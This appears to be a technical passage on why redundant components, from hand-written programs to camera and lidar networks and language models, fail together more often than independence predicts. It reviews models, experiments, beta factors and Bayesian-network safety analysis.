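1. A program picked at random fails on input x with probability θ(x). Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, its failure probability is E[θ], where E stands for the average.
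2. Two teams that work separately amount to two independent picks. On a given input x, both programs fail with probability θ(x)².
3. Averaged over inputs, both fail with probability E[θ²].
4. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product an analyst would get by assuming independence. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that can occur are equally difficult. The two failures are independent for any given input, but the input in actual use is unknown, and a failure of the first program is a sign that the input is hard.

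Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin shows tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the conditions are equally likely. Each coin therefore shows tails half the time, and multiplying gives a probability of 0.25 that both do. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, although neither coin influences the other.

The effect can be much larger when most inputs are easy and a few are hard. In a small example from Littlewood and colleagues, a random program fails on 0.58 per cent of inputs and a random pair fails together on 0.37 per cent, about a hundred times the rate expected if the programs failed independently. The example somewhat overstates the effect because it has only four possible programs, so two teams write the same one 30 per cent of the time.

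In one of Eckhardt and Lee's cases, no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail, about 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures, and the average failure probability is 2 in 10,000. To keep a majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion inputs, an engineer would need seventeen programs, but the independence formula gives five.

A majority vote can even be more likely to fail on an input than a single program. If 60 per cent of the possible programs fail on some input, a vote among three randomly chosen programs fails on it with probability 0.648. Similarly, a car that brakes only when two of three sensors report a pedestrian would do worse than a car with one sensor whenever each sensor is more likely to miss the pedestrian than to detect them. Braking when any one sensor reports a pedestrian avoids this problem, because adding a sensor can then never increase the number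 of missed pedestrians.

The same effect occurs in hardware. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, attributes simultaneous failures of several components to the way their failure probabilities vary between operating environments. In these models, a bad environment can make components fail together even when nothing they share has broken. Safety engineers usually look for the cause of such failures in something physical that the components share, such as a power supply.

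### Making the methods differ

Eckhardt and Lee's two programs come from the same population, so the inputs that are hard for one are hard for the other. The camera and lidar networks come from different populations, because they use different data and different designs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to this case. With one program from method A and one from method B, the result is

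P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the pair fails together less often than independence would predict. Suppose that half of all encounters happen on cool nights and half on hot days. An ordinary camera network misses 5 per cent of pedestrians at night and 0.1 per cent by day, while a network that reads a heat-sensing camera misses 0.1 per cent at night and 5 per cent by day. Each misses 2.55 per cent on average, so multiplying the averages predicts 650 double misses per million encounters. If the two networks' misses are independent within each condition, the true rate is 50 per million.

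This is a good reason to choose sensors with opposite weaknesses, but it is harder to turn into a number that a regulator should accept. In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller had calculated the correlation from two sets of experimental data and found it positive in one and negative in the other, but the negative case was rather contrived. Establishing the negative correlation also took 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other, which no commercial project will have.

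Using different methods also helps less if one of them performs poorly. In heavy rain, the lidar network in the rain example misses more than twice as many pedestrians as the camera network does. Replacing it with a second camera network, as good as the first, would reduce double misses from 210 to 85 per million if the two camera networks missed independently once the weather is known. That is hard to believe, because both networks process the same image.

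Using two different types of sensor reduces the chance that both physically fail at once. Littlewood and colleagues warn that this argument does not apply to design faults in the processing of sensor data. A lidar does not need daylight, but its network may still have trouble detecting a person whose outline merges with a wardrobe.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, and John Knight published the best-known test of independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the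 tests would not filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

The versions were good. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of inputs. But in 1,255 tests at least two versions failed on the same input:

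| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the versions had failed independently at their observed rates, there would probably have been about 127 such tests. The test statistic was 100.5, above the threshold of 2.33 for rejecting independence at the 99 per cent level.

Pairs of versions are more useful for comparison with the car's AND gate. The published counts imply that an average pair failed together on 13 inputs per million, about 36 times as many as would be expected if failures were independent. An average single version failed on 702 per million, so adding a second version still removed about 98 per cent of the failures. Pairs differed widely. One version from Virginia failed on 71 inputs, and two of the Californian versions also failed on all 71 of those inputs. Another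 Californian version failed on 260 inputs, but never on the same input as any version from Virginia.

Some of the shared faults arose because different programmers made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot, when checking whether three points lie on a line, that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed on all 37 of the inputs that made the second fail.

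Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor and leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They said that the versions were casual classroom work with too little testing and that the program was too small. They also cited a UCLA study that used a stricter development process and found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answer that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests were an entry requirement, in addition to the students' own testing. Both programs were small, at about 1,300 lines for UCLA's and an average of 554 for Knight and Leveson's, and the UCLA specification prescribed so much of the design that the teams had less room to differ.

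Knight and Leveson's main answer is that the UCLA study counted identical faults, and that the published papers contain no statistical test of independence. Many of the coincident failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. They add that a NASA group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, later rejected independence for another set of 20 programs.

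The critics may be right that a better process would reduce coincident failures, but they had no experiment that showed it. Knight and Leveson claim their result only for the one application they tested, but it is enough to require anyone who multiplies failure probabilities to show that the failures are independent. For very reliable systems, this may be impossible. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for such systems, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments. Testing the assumption would require enough tests to observe the double failures directly, which would make multiplying unnecessary.

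### How learned components come to share failures

The same reasoning applies to neural networks if θ(x) is the fraction of a development process's possible networks that miss pedestrian x. Several common practices make the same pedestrians difficult for both networks, or correlate the networks' failures more strongly than Eckhardt and Lee's model allows. The overlap between real networks' errors has to be measured.

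**Shared inputs.** The camera and the lidar observe the same pedestrian at the same moment from almost the same place, so a van that hides the pedestrian from one usually hides them from the other. Changing the input slightly can help, but not reliably. Littlewood and colleagues report that Ammann and Knight slightly altered inputs that had caused failures in Knight and Leveson's programs, then ran the programs again. The probability of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99 per cent, depending on the fault. Similarly, a later video image gives a pedestrian detector another chance to detect the pedestrian, but this helps little if the detector is confused by a trolley that appears in both images.

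**Shared training data and labels.** Developers often record camera and lidar data on the same drives. If nobody pushed furniture across the road on those drives, neither network has learned from an example. Shared labels can cause a worse problem. If annotators mark pedestrians in the camera images and software copies the marks into the lidar data, both networks are trained to report nobody wherever an annotator overlooked someone. If the same annotators label the test data and overlook a person there, the test doesn't count an error when both networks miss that person. Knight and Leveson make a similar point about programmers and testers, who are likely to find the same things difficult.

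**A shared pretrained model.** Many developers adapt a network that someone has already trained on a large general dataset. Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that two programs fail independently once the input is fixed, but sharing a pretrained model undermines that assumption. Suppose a tenth of the available pretrained models represent wheelchairs so badly that every detector built on them misses wheelchair users. The probability that two detectors both have this weakness is 1 per cent if their pretrained models were chosen separately and 10 per cent if they share one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made code so cheap that people are again experimenting with many versions of ordinary programs written to one specification. If a single language model writes them all, the versions have a common author, whereas a different student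 wrote each of Knight and Leveson's 27.

Developers may add a monitor that examines the same camera images and stops the car when its output indicates that the camera network has missed something. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of ordinary misses but only 20 per cent of those that involve a trolley, because it also has trouble recognising trolleys. In the dry domain, almost all of the 50 double misses per million involve an unusual object, so the monitor reduces them only to about 40 per million. An analyst who knew only the 90 per cent figure would multiply 50 by 0.1 and expect 5 per million.

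## How often learned models fail together

Researchers have used several measures of the overlap between trained models' errors. These are easy to confuse, and one can be high while another is low.

### Measures of overlap

Suppose developers show a camera network and a lidar network the same 10,000 pedestrians, and each network labels every person as a pedestrian, a cyclist or nothing. The camera network gets 100 wrong and the lidar network gets 200 wrong. These two sets of errors have 20 people in common, and the networks give 12 of those people the same wrong label.

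| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint error rate | 20 / 10,000 | 0.002 |
| Product of the two error rates | 0.01 × 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 12 / 20 | 0.6 |
| Correlation of errors | (0.002 − 0.0002) / √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.98) | 0.13 |

The correlation is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. These two networks are both wrong ten times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, even though the correlation is only 0.13.

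The fault tree needs the joint error rate only for the output that causes the hazard. If the car also brakes for cyclists, a wrong label is dangerous only when it is "nothing". Suppose both networks report "nothing" for 5 of the 20 people. The AND gate's output then has a probability of 5 in 10,000.

That number can't be calculated from how often two models agree when both are wrong. Two far worse networks that were both wrong about the same 2,000 people, and gave the same wrong label for 1,200 of them, would also score 0.6. A detector that can only report "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" has one way to miss somebody, so any two such detectors score 1. Kim, Garg and colleagues point out in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues applied to image classifiers in 2020, ignores which wrong answer the models give. This is a drawback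 for studying exam answers but not for studying missed pedestrians.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes another measure, redundancy effectiveness, which is the improvement a group of programs achieves by voting as a share of the improvement expected if their failures were independent. The two networks in the table have an average error rate of 1.5 per cent. If they failed independently, the pair's error rate would be 0.02 per cent. The actual rate is 0.2 per cent, so the pair achieves 88 per cent of the expected improvement, but its double errors are still ten times as frequent as the fault tree assumes.

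Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give an approximation for two networks that each fail with a small probability p and whose errors have correlation ρ:

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

If the correlation ρ between two networks' failures is much larger than their individual failure rate p, adding the second network divides the failure rate by only about 1/ρ. A correlation of 0.01 therefore limits the improvement to a factor of about 100, however reliable the networks are. In the pedestrian example, the networks miss 0.1% and 0.2% of pedestrians in dry weather, and the budget is 10 double misses per million pedestrians. The car meets that budget only if the correlation is below about 0.006. Gottschalk and colleagues' calculations support the earlier point that proving the correlation is this low takes about as much data as testing the whole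 system directly.

### Language models on benchmark questions

Kim and colleagues compared the answers that 349 language models gave to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and that 71 models gave to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on Hugging Face and 60 per cent on Helm. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13 and 33 per cent of the time, respectively.

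On Hugging Face, two models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and a shared architecture added about 8 points. On Helm, a shared company added only 2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. A developer who picks the two most accurate models available may therefore get a pair whose remaining mistakes are unusually alike.

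But assuming that models choose wrong answers at random underestimates how often they would agree by chance, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) correct for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they take the cases in which at least one is wrong and count how often both give the same wrong answer. They then use the other 36 models to estimate how often this would happen by chance, and find some agreement beyond that estimate.

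Tieman and Markou also tried to predict the excess by compressing the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts, reasoning that texts that compress well together share structure. The excess was 0.17 for the most similar pairs by this measure and 0.09 for the least similar, where 0 means chance. The association is weak, with a rank correlation of about −0.2. Similarity of meaning did not predict the excess. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a combined system more reliable. They also note that their score mixes how often both models fail with how often they agree when they do.

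Models can often choose the same wrong answer yet rarely all fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, but all 15 models failed together on only 1.6 per cent of questions. A majority vote failed on 15.7 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for the best single model.

The joint failure rate depends on the gate that combines the models' failures. When several models answer an exam question, one correct answer is not enough, because nobody knows which model to believe. But one model detecting a pedestrian is enough if the car brakes whenever any model reports one.

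*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) counts joint errors on three sets of questions about how sentences relate to each other. All 32 models contradicted the human answer on 38 questions in the first set, 8 in the second and 4 in the third. Multiplying the models' error rates, which assumes that they err independently, predicts far fewer than one such question in each set. A few very hard questions would have the same effect, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, so the counts do not prove that the models share a particular flaw.

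With numerical estimates, one can calculate how little a further model adds. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models, across 15 small models that made rough estimates of quantities. Averaging n estimates with correlation ρ is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirty estimates are then worth 1.65, and no number of models could be worth more than 1.7. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others, unlike in Kim and colleagues' data. Mistakes in the answer key could have produced some of the overlap, but removing the suspect questions changed the shared error by only about 5 per cent.

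Forecasting errors overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

All these results come from benchmarks. People chose the questions, often because they were hard, so even an accurate joint error rate on a benchmark may not hold in use.

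### N-version machine learning

Fumio Machida of the University of Tsukuba applied N-version programming to learned components in *N-version machine learning models for safety critical systems* (2019). The versions can be different models or one model given different inputs. Later work includes *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025).

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compare the two designs in a driving simulator. They mounted five cameras on a car, at most 60 centimetres to either side of the centre, and took 2,000 images with each. For every image they calculated the share of objects that all versions got wrong, either by missing a real object or by reporting one that was not there.

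The small network YOLOv8n got 19.4 per cent wrong using the centre camera alone. Giving it a second camera reduced the shared errors to 15.5 per cent, and five cameras reduced them to 9.7 per cent. Adding a different network on the same centre image instead reduced them to 9.6 per cent, and five networks reduced them to 4.4 per cent. A second network therefore helped about as much as four more cameras. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of extra cameras, because Nagao and Machida scored every camera on the objects visible from the centre, which the side cameras detected less well.

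Combining networks with different designs halved the overlap in errors in this test but did not remove it. YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, two networks from the YOLO family, shared errors on 14.5 per cent of objects. FCOS and SSD, two detectors with different designs, shared errors on 7.1 per cent. The published figures imply that the average error rate in each pair was about 19 or 20 per cent, so accuracy does not explain the difference. If the errors had been independent, neither pair would have shared errors on more than 4 per cent of objects.

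These percentages combine misses with false reports and come from a simulator, so they cannot go into the pedestrian tree even as rough values. False reports also limit how far a developer can extend the approach. When Nagao and Machida accepted every object that any camera's network reported, a standard accuracy score that penalises both kinds of error fell from 0.52 with one camera to 0.39 with five.

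### Training data, architecture and training objective

Mania and colleagues reported in 2019 that image classifiers make more similar predictions than their accuracies alone would imply. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues reported in 2021 that the classifiers' errors overlap less the more their training methods differ.

Gottschalk and colleagues varied the ingredients one at a time. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters, and other pairs to classify small colour photographs. The two networks in a pair had the same or different training data, architectures and methods of setting the initial weights. The last row of this table follows from the other two if both networks have the average error rate:

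| | Letters, all shared | Letters, none shared | Photographs, all shared | Photographs, none shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Average error rate | 8.8% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| Both wrong | 6.5% | 6.5% | 22% | 26% |

Almost all of the fall in correlation came from separate training data. But the networks with separate data were also less accurate, and for letters the two effects cancelled out, leaving the rate of joint failure about the same. For photographs, the less correlated pair failed together more often, yet a supplier who reported only the correlation could present that pair as an improvement.

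Gottschalk and colleagues found that changing the architecture made hardly any difference, which seems to contradict Nagao and Machida. The likely reason is that Gottschalk and colleagues' alternative architecture had only one additional layer. Nagao and Machida compared FCOS and SSD, which differ more, but did not separate the effects of design and training.

Developers can also train networks to make different mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty that grows when one network assigns a high probability to the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy on letters by almost one percentage point, from 93.5 per cent. A very strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91 to 72 per cent. Two networks with 72 per cent accuracy and no correlation would both be wrong on 7.8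 per cent of letters, compared with 6.5 per cent for the pair trained without the penalty.

Another option is to vary the form of the output. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) studies language models that translate a programming task into a formal specification. When two specifications were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25 per cent of the time if they were written in the same formal language and 22 per cent if they were written in different ones. On another set of tasks, the figure fell from 10 to 6 per cent. Using two languages therefore makes comparing the specifications a better check, because a mismatch shows that at least one is wrong, but the figures do not include how often both were wrong.

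### Camera, lidar and radar

Different sensors give the networks different inputs. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated this by showing each of five networks a three-dimensional handwritten digit from a different angle. The average correlation was 0.24, far lower than for networks that shared an image. Each network was right on only 70 to 82 per cent of digits, but all five were wrong together on about 3 per cent. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been 0.1 per cent. In the letters experiment, five networks that saw the same image were each right 91 per cent of the time and all wrong together on about 4 per cent. The less accurate networks with separate views therefore all failed together about as often as the more accurate networks with a shared view, although the comparison is loose because the tasks differ.

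Data from real roads are now available too. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera network and a lidar network over the same recorded drives from nuScenes, a public benchmark, and noted which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Their counts give the following percentages:

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Product | Both miss |
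|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 57.9 | 50.8 | 29.4 | 37.1 |
| Cars | 42.6 | 28.3 | 12.1 | 23.0 |
| All, within 10 m | 18.7 | 15.6 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All, 10–30 m | 42.5 | 31.0 | 13.2 | 19.7 |
| All, 30–50 m | 62.1 | 42.9 | 26.6 | 35.2 |
| All, beyond 50 m | 77.1 | 62.1 | 47.9 | 58.3 |

In every row, the rate at which both networks miss the same object is higher than the product of their separate miss rates. The camera network finds 42 per cent of all pedestrians but only 27 per cent of those the lidar network misses. Distance alone cannot explain the overlap, which persists within each distance range.

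The problem looks worse at long range when measured by correlation, but worse at short range when measured by the ratio of double misses to the product of the individual miss rates. Within 10 metres the correlation is only 0.16, but double misses are 1.8 times as frequent as the product. Beyond 50 metres the correlation is 0.51 and the ratio is only 1.2. The ratio could not exceed 1.3 there, because the camera network misses 77 per cent of pedestrians. For networks that each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, the ratio could be as high as a thousand, so the modest ratios in the table are no reason to expect modest ratios in a car whose networks rarely miss.

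The miss rates do not mean that a car would hit a third of the pedestrians it met, because the benchmark includes people who are mostly hidden or far away and scores individual images rather than whole encounters. A detection also counts only if it overlaps the person's true position enough when seen from above. A camera network that places a pedestrian half a metre too far away will usually be scored as missing them, although the car might still brake. Cao and colleagues did not study the effect of weather or light, so the table does not show how much of the overlap in misses would disappear if the car stayed out of heavy rain.

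*TransCAR* (2023) reports that the radar in nuScenes misses 78 per cent of pedestrians and 36 per cent of cars, partly because its beams are too wide to pick out small objects. These rates are for the radar alone, but a third sensor's value depends on whether it detects people the other two miss.

Camera and lidar detectors have partly different weaknesses. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compares three camera detectors and three lidar detectors on nuScenes pedestrians. The camera detectors' performance depends more on distance and the person's apparent size, while the lidar detectors' performance depends more on the person's speed and other attributes. Partly hidden pedestrians are harder for both kinds to detect, which fits the earlier example of a van that blocks both views.

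Shared failures can come from the car's software as well as from the pedestrian. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts independence as a reasonable assumption for isolated conditions, such as low sun that blinds a camera but not a radar. That assumption does not carry over to software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it, because a pedestrian can then be missing from the combined picture even though every sensor works.

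### Counting joint misses in operation

Benchmark data are labelled, so researchers can count the objects that every network missed, but data from a car in ordinary service have no labels. In 2018 Berk listed the dependence of errors between sensor technologies as a question for future work, and described a way to estimate each sensor's error rate without labels by comparing redundant sensors. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* tests such a method on real data, with the aim of learning from whole fleets.

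Comparing sensors works well for finding misses that only one of them makes. If the lidar network reports a pedestrian and the camera network doesn't, the recording contains a disagreement that someone can investigate. If both miss the pedestrian, the recording looks the same as one of an empty road. A method that assumes the misses are independent will estimate how often both networks miss by multiplying their miss rates, but independence is the assumption the developer wanted to check.

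Developers can identify some joint misses afterwards. When a network detects a pedestrian at 15 metres, developers can go back through the recording and check whether both networks should have detected the same person at 40 metres. Sudden braking by a human driver can also point to a joint miss. Both methods overlook a pedestrian who steps back onto the pavement before any network or driver notices, so a count from fleet data gives only a lower limit on the joint miss rate. The calculation for an AND gate requires an upper limit.

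## Calculations that allow for dependence

The simplest upper limit on the joint miss rate needs no data about overlap, because it is just the better network's own miss rate. For the camera and lidar networks in dry weather, it gives

P(C and L) ≤ min(0.001, 0.002) = 0.001

This allows up to 1,000 double misses per million encounters, against a budget of 10. The rate would reach 1,000 if the lidar network missed everyone the camera network missed. To justify a lower figure, the developer needs some knowledge of how their misses overlap, which can come from failure records, a model of the conditions both networks share, or testing the networks together.

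### The limit without any assumption

Under this limit, adding the second network does not improve the calculated result, which is the same as for a car with only a camera. The car would meet the budget only if one network alone missed no more than 10 pedestrians per million.

A car that needs reports from two sensors before it brakes can fail more often than its best sensor. In BMW's voting example, three sensors had estimated miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. Every failure to brake involves a miss by at least one of the two better sensors, so the failure rate is at most 3 in 1,002. This upper limit is three times the best sensor's rate and about 270 times the rate for independent sensors.

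This limit would arguably rule out nearly every redundant design, including safe ones. For example, a lidar does not need daylight, so its network is unlikely to miss everyone the camera network misses. An analyst can often lower the limit, without assuming independence, by applying it to each condition separately. In the earlier example of an ordinary and a heat-sensing camera, each network missed 2.55 per cent of pedestrians on average, which allows 25,500 double misses per million encounters. But the heat-sensing network missed only 0.1 per cent at night, and the ordinary network missed only 0.1 per cent by day. This lowers the limit over all encounters to 1,000 per million.

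This helps only when the networks have opposite weaknesses. In the rain example, the camera network is better in both kinds of weather, so the limit for the full domain stays at about 3,000 per million.

### The beta factor

Engineers who work with valves and sensors usually assume that a fixed share of failures has a common cause. They call this share the beta factor, β. The rest of a component's failures count as independent. The standard model is for identical components, so for two unequal networks the analyst has to choose whose misses the share refers to. If β is the share of the camera network's misses that have a cause that also makes the lidar network miss, then

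P(C and L) ≈ β · 0.001 + (1 − β) · 0.001 · 0.002

With β at 5 per cent, the first term is 50 per million and the second is about 2, so the car exceeds its budget fivefold, almost the same result as in the trolley example. The car stays within its budget only if β is no higher than about 0.8 per cent.

The fault tree includes the common cause as a separate basic event. This event forms a minimal cut set by itself because it is enough to make both networks miss. The cut set contains no environmental condition, so no weather limit can remove it.

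A third sensor would not remove it either, because in the standard model a common cause disables every redundant component. In other models, it can disable only some of them. The alpha-factor model has separate shares for causes that disable two components, three components and so on. The binomial failure rate model includes shocks to the whole system, similar to the trolley, in which each component has some probability of failing.

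#### Where beta factors come from

The best source is a record of past failures. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They looked for dangerous failures that stay hidden until someone tests the equipment or needs it, and asked which of them had a root cause in common. These are some of their results:

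| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Of these, in common-cause events | β assumed before | β after the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

For every type of equipment studied, the new factor was at least about twice the old one, so calculations that used the old factors had overestimated the reliability of redundant systems. Some installations had no common-cause events for certain types of equipment, while in others such events made up an excessive share of the failures.

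Even with good records, the estimate of β depends on the counting method. Of 54 failed level transmitters, 41 failed singly and 13 failed in three common-cause events, which disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24 per cent. Counting each common-cause event as a double failure gives 13 per cent, and a third method, which accounts for how many transmitters were close enough to fail together, gives 18 per cent.

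The nuclear industry started collecting such data earlier. According to Hauge and colleagues, an international project has gathered common-cause events from nuclear plants in nine countries since 1994. The Swedish nuclear inspectorate published a database of about 200 events for the safety and relief valves of boiling water reactors. Analysts in the British nuclear industry use a scoring method with eight factors, including physical separation, diversity and safety culture.

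IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, includes a checklist for estimating β in systems without a failure record of their own. It has about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as separation, staff training and control of temperature and humidity. The total score determines β, which ranges from 0.5 to 5 per cent for logic units and from 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and for parts such as valves. Hauge and colleagues think 10 per cent may be too low a maximum for some installations. They also criticise the checklist as insensitive, because a single improvement usually leaves β unchanged.

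The pedestrian car would fail even with the best possible score, which gives a β of 1 per cent, the lowest value for sensors. At that value, there would be about 12 double misses per million.

#### Beta factors for learned components

A high score on this checklist would be little evidence that two networks fail independently. IEC (2010) describes the method as one for hardware-related common-cause failures. A camera and a lidar use different physical principles, so in separate housings they would score well on separation and diversity, even if the same annotators had missed the same pedestrians in both training sets.

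Measured overlap between models' errors is a closer substitute. For two equally reliable networks, the correlation between their errors plays almost the same role as β in the calculation. Gottschalk and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.24 for networks with different views of an object. Using that value as β would give the pedestrian car about 240 double misses per million. But those networks made many errors, and the overlap may be different among the rare errors of a good detector. Knight and Leveson's hand-written programs were far more reliable, and an average pair failed together on 1.8 per cent of the inputs on which an average program failed. That is still more than twice what the budget allows.

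Any such factor also changes when the operating domain changes. Across all weather in the rain example, the lidar network missed 7 per cent of the pedestrians that the camera network missed. In dry weather, where the misses were assumed to be independent, the figure was 0.2 per cent. A developer who estimated β for the full domain and then excluded heavy rain would have to estimate it again.

A beta factor does not identify a condition for an operating limit to exclude. Hauge and colleagues distinguish the root cause of a common-cause failure from the coupling factor, the feature that exposes several components to that cause. In one of their examples, the root cause is sand in a pipe and the coupling factor is that two similar valves are in the same pipe. For the two networks, the root cause is the trolley, and the coupling factor may be that neither network saw a trolley in training. An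 operating limit can remove the root cause, and separate training data can weaken the coupling factor, but the beta factor combines the two in one number.

The factor is still useful when β is unknown, because the developer can calculate that β must stay below 0.8 per cent and ask whether such a low figure is believable. On the evidence above, that figure would need direct proof.

### Modelling the shared conditions

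A Bayesian network makes the shared conditions explicit. Its nodes are variables, such as traffic density or a miss by the camera network, and arrows connect each variable to the ones it directly influences. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of a particular set of values for all the variables.

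For the dry-weather case, a node for "unusual object" would have arrows to both networks' misses. Adding up the situations in which both networks miss would give the same 50 double misses per million as before.

A fault tree could produce the same figure if it included the unusual object as a single shared event, as it did heavy rain. A Bayesian network is more useful when a condition has several levels, when one condition influences another, or when a cause only sometimes has its effect. Werling and colleagues find fault trees valuable for a first indication of risk but often insufficient for a detailed model, mainly because each event must be either true or false. They consider it straightforward to convert a tree into a network later.

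#### Two measures of importance

To choose what to exclude, a developer wants to know how much each condition contributes to the top event. Fault tree analysts have several measures for this. Two common ones, for a top event T and a condition N, are

Birnbaum importance = P(T given N) − P(T given not N)

risk reduction worth = P(T) / P(T given not N)

The first formula holds if N is independent of the other basic events. In general, Birnbaum importance is the rate at which the probability of the top event, P(T), changes as the probability of N changes. Risk reduction worth is the factor by which P(T) falls if N never occurs.

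In the rain example, both networks miss 4,170 pedestrians per million in heavy rain, 2 in dry weather and 210 overall. Heavy rain therefore has a Birnbaum importance of about 0.004 and a risk reduction worth of about 105. In the earlier example, freezing fog occurred in one encounter in 100,000 and made both networks miss half the pedestrians. It has a Birnbaum importance of 0.5 but a risk reduction worth of only 3.5. Risk reduction worth takes account of how often a condition occurs, so a developer who has to limit the average miss rate should use it. Birnbaum importance is the better guide when the limit applies to each condition separately.

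#### The same system as a tree and as a network

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) applies both measures to a fault tree and a Bayesian network of the same perception system, using invented data. The system has two sensors, and the top event is that the system misses an object. Sensor 1 has difficulty with small or hidden objects, and sensor 2 with dense traffic and distant objects.

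In the tree, all four conditions are independent, and an AND gate joins the two sensors' misses. In the network, dense traffic also makes it more likely that something hides the object, so traffic affects both sensors. The network's gates are slightly imperfect. For example, if both sensors miss an object, the system still finds it 5 per cent of the time.

| Condition | Birnbaum importance (× 10⁻⁴), tree | Birnbaum importance (× 10⁻⁴), network | Risk reduction worth, tree | Risk reduction worth, network |
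|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small object | 3.78 | 3.12 | 2.8 | 1.50 |
| Largely hidden object | 3.36 | 4.39 | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| Dense traffic | 2.94 | 3.35 | infinite | 3.59 |
| Distant object | 3.92 | 3.52 | infinite | 2.31 |

In the tree, keeping the car out of dense traffic makes the top event impossible, so the developer could stop there. But in the network, this restriction only divides the probability by 3.59. The published tables imply a miss rate in the network of about 186 objects per million before the restriction, so about 52 per million would remain. If the budget were 10 per million, a developer who relied on the tree would approve a domain with about five times the allowed misses.

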